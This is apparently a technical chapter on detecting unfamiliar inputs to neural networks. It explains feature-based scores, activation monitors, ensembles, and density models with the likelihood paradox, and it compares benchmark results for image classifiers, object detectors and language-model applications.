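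### Scores from the features

The Mahalanobis score applies the distance used above for image properties to the features, measuring from the mean of the nearest class. Developers compute the mean feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class on the training data, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around their class means. The squared distance is

$$D^2(x) = \min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_k)$$

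Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and an input deviates from the class mean by 2 in each. The squared distance is 4/4 + 4/0.25 = 1 + 16 = 17. The second feature contributes nearly all of it because a deviation of 2 is four standard deviations for that feature but only one for the first.

The Mahalanobis score works well if the features of each class form a cloud of roughly the same elliptical shape. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that Ren and colleagues showed in 2021 that it works poorly for unfamiliar classes that resemble the trained ones. Their relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to a single cloud fitted to all the training features, which removes variation that all the classes share. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that the plain score also accepts unfamiliar inputs with short feature vectors, because the distance depends strongly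 on vector length. Scaling every vector to the same length before computing the means and covariance corrects this.

The nearest-neighbour score is the same distance between embeddings that is used to measure coverage. Developers usually take the distance to the *k*-th nearest training example, so that a single odd training image cannot make the inputs near it look familiar. This score assumes nothing about the shape of the classes, and *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) notes that it can be effective when simple assumptions about shape fail.

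Virtual-logit matching, or ViM, combines features with logits. Training features vary mostly in a limited number of directions. ViM measures the length *r* of the part of *z* that lies outside those directions, multiplies it by a constant α, and treats the result as the logit of an additional "unfamiliar" class. The score is that class's confidence:

$$\text{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r}}{e^{\alpha r} + \sum_k e^{f_k}}$$

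The constant scales the extra logit to about the same size as the ordinary ones on training data. With logits of (4, 1, 0) and α = 2, the score is 0.11 if *r* = 1 and 0.87 if *r* = 3. The two inputs have the same logits, so no score that uses only logits could separate them.

Some unfamiliar inputs produce a few abnormally large features, which inflate the logits. ReAct replaces every feature above a limit *c* with *c*, recomputes the logits, and then takes the energy. If a logit is the sum of three features, an unfamiliar input with features (1, 1, 9) has a logit of 11, and a familiar one with (2, 2, 1.5) has 5.5. Clipping at 2 reduces the first to 4 and leaves the second unchanged, so the familiar input now has the higher logit. The network can still use the unclipped features for its answer. Two later scores, ASH and SCALE, also change the features before computing the energy. ASH sets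 the smaller features to zero and rescales the rest.

### Stored patterns and boxes

A monitor can also record which internal states occurred on the training data and reject inputs that produce new ones. In 2018, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka proposed writing each neuron's output as 1 if it is positive and 0 if not, so outputs of (0.7, 0, 2.1, 0) become the pattern 1010. The monitor stores the patterns from the training data and accepts a new input if its pattern differs from some stored pattern in at most κ places. The number of differing places is called the Hamming distance. If the stored patterns are 1010 and 0111, then 1011 is one place away from 1010, so the monitor accepts it with κ = 1 but rejects it with κ = 0.

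The choice of κ greatly affects how many patterns each stored pattern covers. With 40 neurons, a stored pattern covers only itself when κ = 0, but 821 patterns when κ = 2. Cheng and colleagues describe a compact decision diagram that checks a pattern in time proportional to the number of neurons. A graphics processor can also compare the pattern with all the stored ones in parallel.

In *Node co-activations as a means of error detection*, Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2022) count rare pairs of active neurons instead of unusual patterns. For neurons *n* and *m*, they calculate what share of the training inputs that activate *n* also activate *m*. If this share is low but both neurons fire on a new input, the pair adds one to the score. They trained four small networks, each with one class left out, such as ankle boots. Images of the missing class produced far more rare pairs on average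 than images of the trained classes. The difference between wrongly and correctly classified images was much smaller. Some images of trained classes also had many rare pairs, so the count seems better suited to detecting changes in the inputs over time than to rejecting single images.

On/off patterns don't record how strongly a neuron fires. Henzinger and colleagues' box monitor, from 2019, uses these values. It groups the training features of each class into clusters and draws a box around each cluster, from the lowest to the highest value of every feature. The monitor rejects an input if its features lie outside every box for the predicted class.

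One extreme training example can stretch a box. A Gaussian monitor avoids this by giving each neuron an interval that contains about 95% of its training values for the class. But if 100 neurons behaved independently, only 0.6% of familiar inputs would have all 100 values inside their intervals, so the monitor counts how many are inside and compares the count with a threshold. The monitor also doesn't account for how neurons vary together. If a class has one cluster of features near (1, 1) and another near (5, 5), separate intervals accept (1, 5), which would be rejected if each cluster had its own box.

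*Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) combines the two methods in its title by computing intervals within each cluster. In the tests, an alarm counted as correct only if the network's answer was wrong. The combination improved on the plain Gaussian monitor for CIFAR-10 but made little difference for German traffic signs. Watching only the neurons with the most influence on the predicted class did not greatly reduce detection.

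### Disagreement between several answers

An ensemble consists of several networks trained for the same task from different starting weights. Familiar inputs should lead them to similar answers, while on unfamiliar ones their answers depend more on the accidents of training. One measure of disagreement among *M* networks is

$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

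where $p_m$ is the list of confidences from network *m* and *H* is entropy, which is highest when the confidences are evenly spread. If one network gives two classes confidences of (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both networks give (0.5, 0.5), the average is the same but the disagreement is zero, because each of them is undecided in the same way.

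Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. It runs the same input several times, randomly switching off some neurons on each run, and measures how much the outputs vary. Schotschneider and colleagues note that this can detect misclassified images in datasets such as CIFAR-10. Neither an ensemble nor Monte Carlo dropout helps when all the outputs are wrong in the same way, which can easily happen because the networks learn from the same data.

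### Storage and running costs

| Score | What the monitor stores | Extra work for each input | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top confidence, energy | A threshold | Almost none | No |
| ODIN | Temperature and step size | A gradient and a second run | No |
| Mahalanobis | Class means and a covariance matrix | A distance to each class mean | No |
| Nearest neighbours | Features of the training examples | A search through them | No |
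| ViM | The main directions of the features, and α | A matrix multiplication | No |
| ReAct | A clipping limit | A second run of the output layer | No |
| Patterns and boxes | Patterns, or two limits per neuron and box | A lookup or comparison | No |
| Dropout | The number of runs | Several runs | Only if the network was trained without dropout |
| Ensemble | Several networks | A run of each network | Yes, one training per network |

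These methods can differ greatly in how much storage they need. For ResNet-50 and 1,000 classes, the Mahalanobis score needs about 6 million numbers, or 25 MB. Storing the features of all 1.2 million training images for the nearest-neighbour score takes nearly 10 GB, though developers can store a sample instead. 50,000 patterns of 40 neurons fit into 250 kB.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured running time for batches of 200 images on ResNet-50 in *OpenOOD v1.5*. Top confidence and ReAct added little to the network's own running time, but some scores, including nearest neighbours and ASH, could increase it by orders of magnitude. They also warn that stored training features can expose private data to an attacker.

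### How the scores ranked on OpenOOD

Researchers long chose their own datasets for testing their scores, sometimes using only those on which their method did well. In response, *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) provided a common set of tests and a shared implementation of 35 methods. Version 1.5 extended this to larger datasets and treated near and far OOD inputs separately. Near-OOD images resemble the training data. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 photographs are near OOD, and house numbers, handwritten digits, textures and scenes are far OOD.

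ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, which makes similarity hard to judge, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD test sets into near and far by how well existing scores detected them. Near OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet partly because of how the sets were sorted. The table gives their AUROC results for some of the post-hoc scores, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
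|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

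No score was best in every test. ASH was the best of these on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10. For near OOD inputs, nearest neighbours ranked first on CIFAR-10 but second to last on ImageNet. The gain from a more elaborate score also depended on the kind of input. On ImageNet, ASH improved on the top confidence by about 10 points for far OOD inputs but only 2 for near OOD inputs.

Changing the training sometimes helped more than changing the score. Training with AugMix, which adds distorted and blended versions of the training images, raised ASH's result on near-OOD inputs for ImageNet from 0.782 to 0.822. Special training methods such as LogitNorm, which reached 0.923 on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, had no such advantage on ImageNet.

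Zhang and colleagues also added blurred, noisy and stylised images of the trained classes to the in-distribution test set. This lowered the AUROC of most scores by more than 10 points on near OOD for ImageNet, because the scores flagged many of these images as unfamiliar.

### What newer benchmarks found

ASH's good results depended on the network's architecture. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results on the same ImageNet test sets for Swin-T, which is a transformer, unlike ResNet-50. ASH's FPR@95 averaged 94.8%, about the same as the 95% expected from random guessing, while top confidence averaged 57.9%. The paper's own score had the best average, 39.2%, and led on both near sets, but a Mahalanobis variant beat it on two of the three far sets.

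Results also depend on how the network was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) applied 21 scores to 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different recipes. SCALE had the best mean rank, 5.15, but its performance varied widely between recipes. ReAct, ASH and SCALE performed at or near their best on the version trained with the original recipe, which they were probably developed for. Newer recipes that blend training images raise accuracy but also change the features these scores rely on. Averaged over all the scores, detection improved with accuracy up to the original network's 76% and then declined slightly.

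GRAM, a 2020 score that compares products of neuron outputs in several layers with those seen in training, was much steadier, with a mean rank of 6.54. In OpenOOD v1.5 it had been one of the weakest scores on ImageNet, with an AUROC of 0.617 for near OOD. The results may differ partly because Krumpl and colleagues also tested on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothes and synthetic images that imitate sensor failures.

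They also measured how well each score separates the network's right answers from its wrong ones on familiar images. The top confidence had an AUROC of 0.85, nearest neighbours 0.63 and GRAM 0.50, which is no better than guessing. A developer who picks GRAM because it detects unfamiliar images would therefore need another monitor for errors on familiar ones.

The hardest test for near OOD comes from labelling errors. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier review had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. It found 655 that clearly show something outside those classes, such as an aquarium fish (a Denison barb) labelled as an electric ray. These images were collected in the same way as the familiar ones, so a score cannot separate the two groups by their source.

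The table gives the lowest FPR@95 that any of 21 scores achieved on each test set, for ResNet-50 and for EVA02, a much larger and newer transformer.

| OOD images | Kind | ResNet-50 | EVA02 | Best score for EVA02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | Far | 31.4% | 1.2% | ViM |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 44.9% | 5.8% | Mahalanobis++ |
| Textures | Far | 33.7% | 21.2% | Mahalanobis++ |
| NINCO | Near | 59.4% | 16.9% | Mahalanobis++ |
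| SSB-hard | Near | 73.1% | 33.1% | ViM |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Near | 80.2% | 65.0% | Mahalanobis++ |

On the older sets, replacing the network improved detection far more than choosing between good scores usually does. Part of this improvement may come from EVA02's earlier training on ImageNet-21k. The SSB-hard classes come from this larger collection, so they were not new to the network. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, even the best combination of network and score accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images. Scores from the Mahalanobis family were best for six of the eight networks. ASH accepted at least 86% of the unfamiliar images on every network.

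These figures are also optimistic in one respect, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best score for each set after seeing the results. A developer has to choose a score before knowing which unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

Errors in the test sets also affect the rankings. Many older OOD sets contain images of classes the network was trained on, so a monitor that correctly accepts them appears to fail. EVA02's average FPR@95 fell from 22.6% to 12.2% on cleaned samples of 11 such sets. *Decodable but Not Detectable* describes near-OOD tests in which researchers mistakenly label a class as unfamiliar although the network trained on it. The result partly reflects this contamination instead of the quality of the score.

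Other recent comparisons do not produce a consistent winner either. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) ranks 16 scores over eight tasks. CADRef had the best mean rank by AUROC, but that rank was 4.0, so other scores beat it on some tasks. Energy ranked slightly ahead of the top confidence by AUROC but behind it by FPR@95. On images of plankton, *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025) found that energy and ReAct were stronger for near OOD, and a score based on the features' residual (*r* in ViM) was stronger for far OOD. On ImageNet, though, ReAct's advantage had been greater for far OOD. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), which turns boxes around features into a graded score, states that no method has consistently won across datasets and architectures.

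Developers therefore need to compare several scores on their own network, using near-OOD examples from their own application. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the leading scores on established benchmarks are usually reliable for networks trained in the standard way. For networks trained with newer recipes, they recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours, relative Mahalanobis or GRAM.

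### Networks that compare images with words

Vision-language models such as CLIP classify an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of class names, so a developer can add names without retraining. *OpenHAIV* (2025) mentions an extension of OpenOOD for such models. One of the scores it covers, NegLabel, adds a list of names outside the trained classes and computes the share of the total similarity that falls on the permitted names:

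$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{permitted}} e^{\cos(x,t)/0.01}}{\sum_{\text{permitted}} e^{\cos(x,t)/0.01} + \sum_{\text{added}} e^{\cos(x,t)/0.01}}$$

Here cos(*x*, *t*) is the cosine similarity between the image and the name *t*. If an image has a similarity of 0.28 to "electric ray" and 0.30 to the added name "Denison barb", and all other names contribute negligibly, the share is 12%. Without the added name it would be 100%.

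The result depends heavily on the list of names. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight such models on their 655 images. On average, the models accepted 74.6% of the images with names from a general dictionary, 58.6% when a language model generated 20 closely related names for each permitted class, and 13.8% with the correct names of the unfamiliar objects. However, a developer who knew those correct names in advance would have little need for the monitor.

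### Object detectors

An object detector can find objects of many classes in one image, so a monitor cannot simply compare the image's features with those of one predicted class. In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022) therefore ignore the classes. They compute one interval per neuron from 500 street images and score a new image by the share of neurons whose values fall outside their intervals. The new image's *p*-value is the share of 100 further familiar images that score at least as high, so it is 0.03 if three of them do. A low *p*-value means that the image is unusual.

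All 100 images from KITTI, another collection of German street scenes, received a *p*-value of 0, so the monitor detected every image that came from this different dataset. However, it may have responded to a different camera and rejected images that the detector could handle, since KITTI also shows cars and pedestrians as seen from a vehicle. The tests with added noise are more informative because they compare the *p*-values with the detector's performance. Noise that people could barely notice sharply reduced the share of objects found, stronger noise left none correctly detected, and the *p*-values fell as the noise increased.

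Other monitors score each detected object separately. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that a common benchmark for them runs a detector on images from other collections and counts every detection there as wrong, whether or not the box contains an unfamiliar object. The benchmark also cannot measure how often the detector overlooks an unfamiliar object, such as an overturned lorry, because an object without a box gets no score.

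Schotschneider and colleagues report that in 2024 Yatbaz and colleagues built a monitor to predict whether a detector that uses laser scans has missed an object. The monitor examines neuron outputs from several of the detector's layers. Early layers were more useful for this than the final layer, which provides the features for most classifier scores.

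## Scoring an input with a separate model

A network trained only to distinguish cars from pedestrians can discard anything that doesn't help with that task, including signs that an input is unfamiliar. A score computed from the network's features then misses those signs. Developers can avoid this by training a separate model on the inputs themselves, usually without labels, and using it to score each new input.

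Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* proposed using a separate model to estimate the density of the training inputs. If a new input falls where the density is low, the system treats the network's output as unreliable, because the network had few similar examples to learn from. Bishop demonstrated the method on a network that monitors oil flow in pipelines carrying several fluids at once.

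A density adds up to 1 over all possible inputs, so it has to fall off far from the data, unlike a classifier's confidences, which add up to 100% for every input. Kernel density estimation is often good enough when each input is a handful of sensor readings. But for photographs with thousands of pixels, nearly every new one is far from all the stored ones, so developers turned to neural networks that learn the structure of the inputs.

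### Autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of an encoder *f*, which compresses an input into a few numbers, and a decoder *g*, which tries to rebuild the input from them. Developers train both on familiar inputs only, and the score is the reconstruction error:

$$\text{score}(x) = \lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2$$

Suppose two thermometers always agree, so every training input has the form (*t*, *t*), with *t* from 1 to 10. An autoencoder can store the average of the two readings and output it twice. If one thermometer fails and the input is (3, 1), the reconstruction is (2, 2) and the score is 1 + 1 = 2. But if a faulty amplifier multiplies (5, 5) by 10, the autoencoder reproduces (50, 50) and the score is 0, although a simple range test would catch the fault.

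Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that this happens with every fully trained linear autoencoder. If the autoencoder compresses each input to *d* numbers, it has zero reconstruction error everywhere on the *d*-dimensional flat surface that best fits the training data. That surface extends infinitely, so it includes points arbitrarily far from all the data. Bouman and Heskes also found similar regions in small non-linear autoencoders trained on artificial data.

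Training lowers an autoencoder's error on familiar inputs but does not constrain its error on other inputs, as *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) points out. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) shows that an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits can also reconstruct fragments of digits, characters from other alphabets and entirely black images, which a dead camera would also produce.

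An autoencoder that stores fewer numbers is less able to copy arbitrary inputs, but it also reconstructs familiar ones less accurately. Bouman and Heskes still found failures with narrow autoencoders. Another remedy is to measure how unusual the stored numbers are. This would catch the amplifier fault, because the stored average of 50 is far outside the training range. It would miss an unfamiliar input that produces ordinary stored numbers.

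The 2021 paper instead turns the reconstruction error into a probability density, which is high where the error is low. Since the density must add up to 1, training has to raise the error on unfamiliar inputs relative to familiar ones. The resulting autoencoder reconstructs far fewer unfamiliar inputs.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns against reading reconstruction error as a calibrated probability. An error of 0.2 does not mean a 20% chance that the input is abnormal, whichever version developers use.

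### Models that compute a likelihood

Some generative models, which learn to produce new examples like their training data, also compute a density for any input, usually called its likelihood. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the previous ones and multiplies the probabilities. A normalizing flow such as Glow transforms the input *x* reversibly into a list of numbers *z* that should follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Its log-likelihood is

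$$\log p(x) = \log p_{\text{Gauss}}(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second term corrects for how much the transformation stretches the space around *x*. If *x* is a single number and *z* = 2*x*, for example, the Gaussian density of *z* at the centre is 0.40, and the density of *x* there is twice as high, 0.80, because the same probability lies within half the width.

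In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on one set of images and computed the likelihood it assigned to another. They report the likelihood in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

| Training images | Bits for test images of the same kind | Bits for other images |
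|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases, the model gave the unfamiliar images the higher likelihood. The gap for house numbers is 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 values, or about 3,300 bits per image. The same thing happened with PixelCNN and with variational autoencoders, which estimate the likelihood approximately. Averaging five Glow models did not help. However, a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers.

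Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits for the model trained on CIFAR-10. Reducing an image's contrast also raised its likelihood. This is a serious problem for a safety monitor, because fog reduces contrast and a dead camera produces a single-colour image. A monitor that rejects only low likelihoods could rate both as more normal than a clear view of the road.

### Why the likelihood is misleading

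Nalisnick and colleagues trace the result to the spread of the pixel values. Images of house numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs, but their values vary less. Suppose a model has correctly learned that each of 3,072 values follows a Gaussian with a variance of 1. If the values in an unfamiliar image have a variance of only 0.8, they lie closer to the peak, and the log-likelihood per value is on average 0.1 higher than for a training image. Over the whole image, the difference is 307, which makes the likelihood about 10¹³³ times as high.

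Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from a more general formula by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. If *P* is the distribution of familiar inputs, *Q* that of unfamiliar ones, and the model has learned *P* perfectly, the average advantage of familiar inputs in log-likelihood is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

The KL divergence measures how much *Q* differs from *P* and is never negative. *H* is the entropy, which is higher for more varied inputs. If the unfamiliar inputs are much less varied, the drop in entropy can outweigh the divergence. In the Gaussian example, the divergence is 0.012 per value and the entropy falls by 0.112, so familiar inputs have a disadvantage of 0.1. Better training can't remove this disadvantage, because the model in the example is already perfect.

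*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that density also depends on how engineers choose to represent the input. Suppose a sensor measures square tiles whose sides are spread evenly between 0 and 1 m. If it reports side length, every tile has a density of 1. If it reports area, a tile with a side of 0.1 m has a density of 5 and one with a side of 0.9 m has a density of 0.56. A detector that rejects densities below 1 would therefore accept both tiles by side length but reject the larger one by area.

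### Density and typicality

Inputs with the highest density can be extremely rare. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, the density at the centre is about 10²¹⁷ times as high as at a distance of $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$. Yet about 99.7% of samples lie between 29.5 and 33.7 from the centre.

This is because there is so little space near the centre. A thin shell at a distance of 31.6 has 10⁹⁹⁹ times the volume of an equally thin one at 3.16. The density in the outer shell is lower by a factor of only about 10²¹⁵, so it contains far more of the probability. The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set. An input at the centre has the highest possible density but is far from this set.

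*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) suggests that simple images lie on surfaces with few dimensions, where the density can be very high although the total probability is very small. This may explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a high likelihood but never generates them. The paper's method estimates an input's local dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which the input can vary and remain plausible under the model. It treats the input as familiar only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high enough.

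### Testing typicality

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, reject inputs whose likelihood is either too low or too high. Their test takes a batch of *M* inputs and computes

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat H\right|$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of −log *p* over the training data. The developers draw many batches from held-out familiar data and set the threshold at the value that 99% of them stay below.

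For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches, while wrongly flagging about 1% of familiar batches. But it flagged only about 20% of 150-image batches of CIFAR-100 photographs. A model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same likelihoods as faces, so no likelihood threshold could separate the two.

Needing batches is a drawback in a vehicle, because it may have to react to a single image and because consecutive video frames are not independent. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that the typical set is hard to define for distributions more complex than a Gaussian. An average likelihood close to the normal one is therefore only a rough sign that an input belongs to the typical set.

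### Subtracting the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the background dominates the likelihood. On small pictures of clothes, the likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels. They therefore train a second model on copies of the training data with some values, typically 10% to 20%, changed at random. These changes destroy most of the objects' structure but keep the general statistics. The score is the original model's log-likelihood minus the second model's, and a low score suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

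Suppose a digit has 650 background pixels and 134 others, while a shirt has 400 and 384. If the main model gives each background pixel a log-likelihood of −0.1 and each other pixel −3, the totals are −467 for the digit and −1,192 for the shirt, so the digit looks more normal. Suppose the second model gives the same values except for the shirt's other pixels, which get −4 because only the main model was trained on shirts. Subtracting the second model's total from the main model's then gives 0 for the digit and 384 for the shirt.

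For models trained on images of clothes, this raised the AUROC for detecting digits from 0.089 to 0.994. For models trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.095 to 0.931. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of noise using other unfamiliar images, but they also describe a way to choose it using simulated ones.

In a harder and more realistic task, they trained a model on DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on fragments from classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood depended heavily on how many of the letters were G or C, which varies between bacteria. The ratio reduced this effect, but the AUROC rose only from 0.626 to 0.755.

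### Reconstruction with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To use one as a detector, engineers add noise to an input, have the model remove the noise, and measure how much the result differs from the original. The model should restore a familiar image almost exactly but make an unfamiliar one look more like the training data.

The amount of noise has an effect similar to the number of values an autoencoder stores. The model can restore almost any input if the noise is too weak, but if it is too strong, the model replaces even a familiar car with a different one. Using several noise levels can give more information than using one, but each level needs its own reconstruction, which often takes many runs of the model.

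### How the repairs compare

Kim and Yoon tested several repairs with the same type of flow on ten pairs of datasets. The table shows the AUROC for five pairs, with the training images named first.

| Score | CIFAR-10, house numbers | Faces, house numbers | CIFAR-10, faces | Faces, CIFAR-10 | Digits, clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.635 | 0.582 | 0.979 |
| Likelihood corrected for image complexity | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.625 | 0.574 | 0.341 |
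| Typicality | 0.887 | 0.949 | 0.363 | 0.608 | 0.969 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.446 | 0.702 | 0.183 | 0.087 |
| Kim and Yoon's repair | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Similarity alone | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The older repairs help on some pairs and hurt on others. The likelihood ratio worked well for a model trained on clothes and tested on digits, but it falls to 0.087 for a model trained on digits and tested on clothes. Developers can't tell which repair to use unless they know whether the unfamiliar inputs will be simpler or more complex than the familiar ones.

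Kim and Yoon's repair adds noise to each image before computing its likelihood, with more noise for images that are less similar to the training data. They measure similarity as the highest cosine similarity between the image's features and those of any training image, using features from a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet. Since noise lowers the likelihood, unfamiliar images now score lower. The repair works about as well when the flow receives only the noise.

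The reason is in the last row, where the similarity alone did at least as well as the repair on nine of the ten pairs. Most of the useful information therefore seems to come from the pretrained network, not the flow. When Kim and Yoon replaced the real similarities with artificial, less informative ones, the likelihood did better than the similarities alone, with an AUROC of about 0.81 compared with about 0.76. For the image pairs in the table, though, the simpler detector is the better choice.

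### Density models for sensor readings and embeddings

The likelihood is much more reliable for data with fewer dimensions. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested 14 methods on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. A plain likelihood threshold on a normalizing flow had the best average AUROC, 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the next best method. It ranked first or second on 40% of the datasets. Kim and colleagues attribute this to tables having fewer dimensions than images, and to columns being less correlated than neighbouring pixels.

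They chose each method's settings by its average AUROC on these same datasets, which requires labelled anomalies, so a developer without such labels might do worse. Still, the result supports Bishop's original idea for systems such as a collision-avoidance computer with five input variables.

Developers can also fit a density model to image embeddings instead of pixels, though the model then can't detect differences that the embeddings omit. In the same study, this approach gave an AUROC of 0.953 on CIFAR-10 and 0.910 on photographs of industrial products, but only 0.584 on house numbers.

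### Comparing images with names and asking about scenes

A vision-language model such as CLIP, which compares images with class names, can also protect any kind of network as a separate detector. The detector rejects an image if no permitted class name is similar enough to it.

A broad training set doesn't ensure that the detector ignores harmless changes. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested CLIP on familiar classes with altered appearance, such as blurred photographs and drawings. The scores for these images overlapped heavily with those for unfamiliar classes, so a threshold that rejects the unfamiliar classes also rejects many recognisable objects.

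Lu and colleagues' remedy is to learn additional text embeddings, some for the permitted classes and some for everything else. They fit a Gaussian to the image embeddings of each class and use points from its low-density outer region to represent everything else. The score is the input's similarity to the permitted text embeddings minus its similarity to the others. They report an improvement of 15% to 19% over earlier methods on near-OOD images. However, the more recent tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues showed that fine distinctions between classes remain hard.

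Class names also don't describe how objects are arranged. An image of an overturned lorry may still be more similar to "lorry" than to any other name, in which case the monitor accepts it. A multimodal model, which takes images and text and writes text, can answer a broader question, such as whether anything in the scene could confuse a driving system. Its answer can name the lorry and explain the danger, which is information a single score doesn't contain.

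Such a model has usually learned from far more varied images than the driving network. This helps it recognise the lorry, but it also means that whether it classes an image as unusual is a poor guide to whether the driving network can handle that image. Developers therefore have to compare its answers with the driving network's actual errors.

The model's response time is another constraint. If it takes 2 seconds to answer, a car at 30 m/s travels 60 m before the answer arrives, and a camera running at 15 images per second delivers 30 more images. With one question per second and a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, the car would also receive an average of 36 false alarms per hour.

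Comparing embeddings is much faster. Checking one image against 10,000 stored embeddings of 2,048 numbers takes about 20 million multiplications, roughly 0.5% of what ResNet-50 needs to process a standard image. Engineers can run this check on every image and send only suspicious ones to the slower model. The slower model can then filter out false alarms or suggest a response, but it never receives unfamiliar scenes that the fast check misses. The car also needs a safe way to behave while it waits for the slower model's output.

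### Unfamiliar inputs to language models

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to define for a language model trained on much of the web, because almost any ordinary question resembles something in its training data, and few developers who use the model can search that data. For a deployed application, a more useful standard is the set of requests it is meant to handle.

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer questions about its boilers. The model has information about chickenpox, but a question about it is outside the application's domain. A question about a boiler released last week is inside the domain, but the model may have no information about that boiler. Detecting the first question requires a description or examples of permitted requests, while detecting the second requires checking whether the model has the necessary facts.

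Hodge and colleagues note that the operational design domain (ODD) of a fully autonomous car covers the whole real world. Similarly, no topic is outside the domain of a general-purpose chatbot, but its developers can still test for unfamiliar languages, corrupted text or tasks that the model performs badly.

Language models are autoregressive, so they can compute the likelihood of a prompt, but likelihood has the same weakness here as it does for images. A common phrase gets a high likelihood whatever its topic, and a long prompt gets a lower likelihood than a short one because it contains more words. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of words corrects for length but not for common phrasing.

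A likelihood ratio can correct for both if the company has also trained a copy of the model on its own boiler questions, with the original serving as the background model. Suppose "How do I bleed a radiator?" has a log-likelihood of −25 under the original and −18 under the copy, while "What is the capital of France?" has −12 under the original and −14 under the copy. The copy alone assigns a higher likelihood to the question about France. Subtracting the original's log-likelihood from the copy's gives +7 for the radiator question and −2 for the France question, which correctly ranks the radiator question higher.

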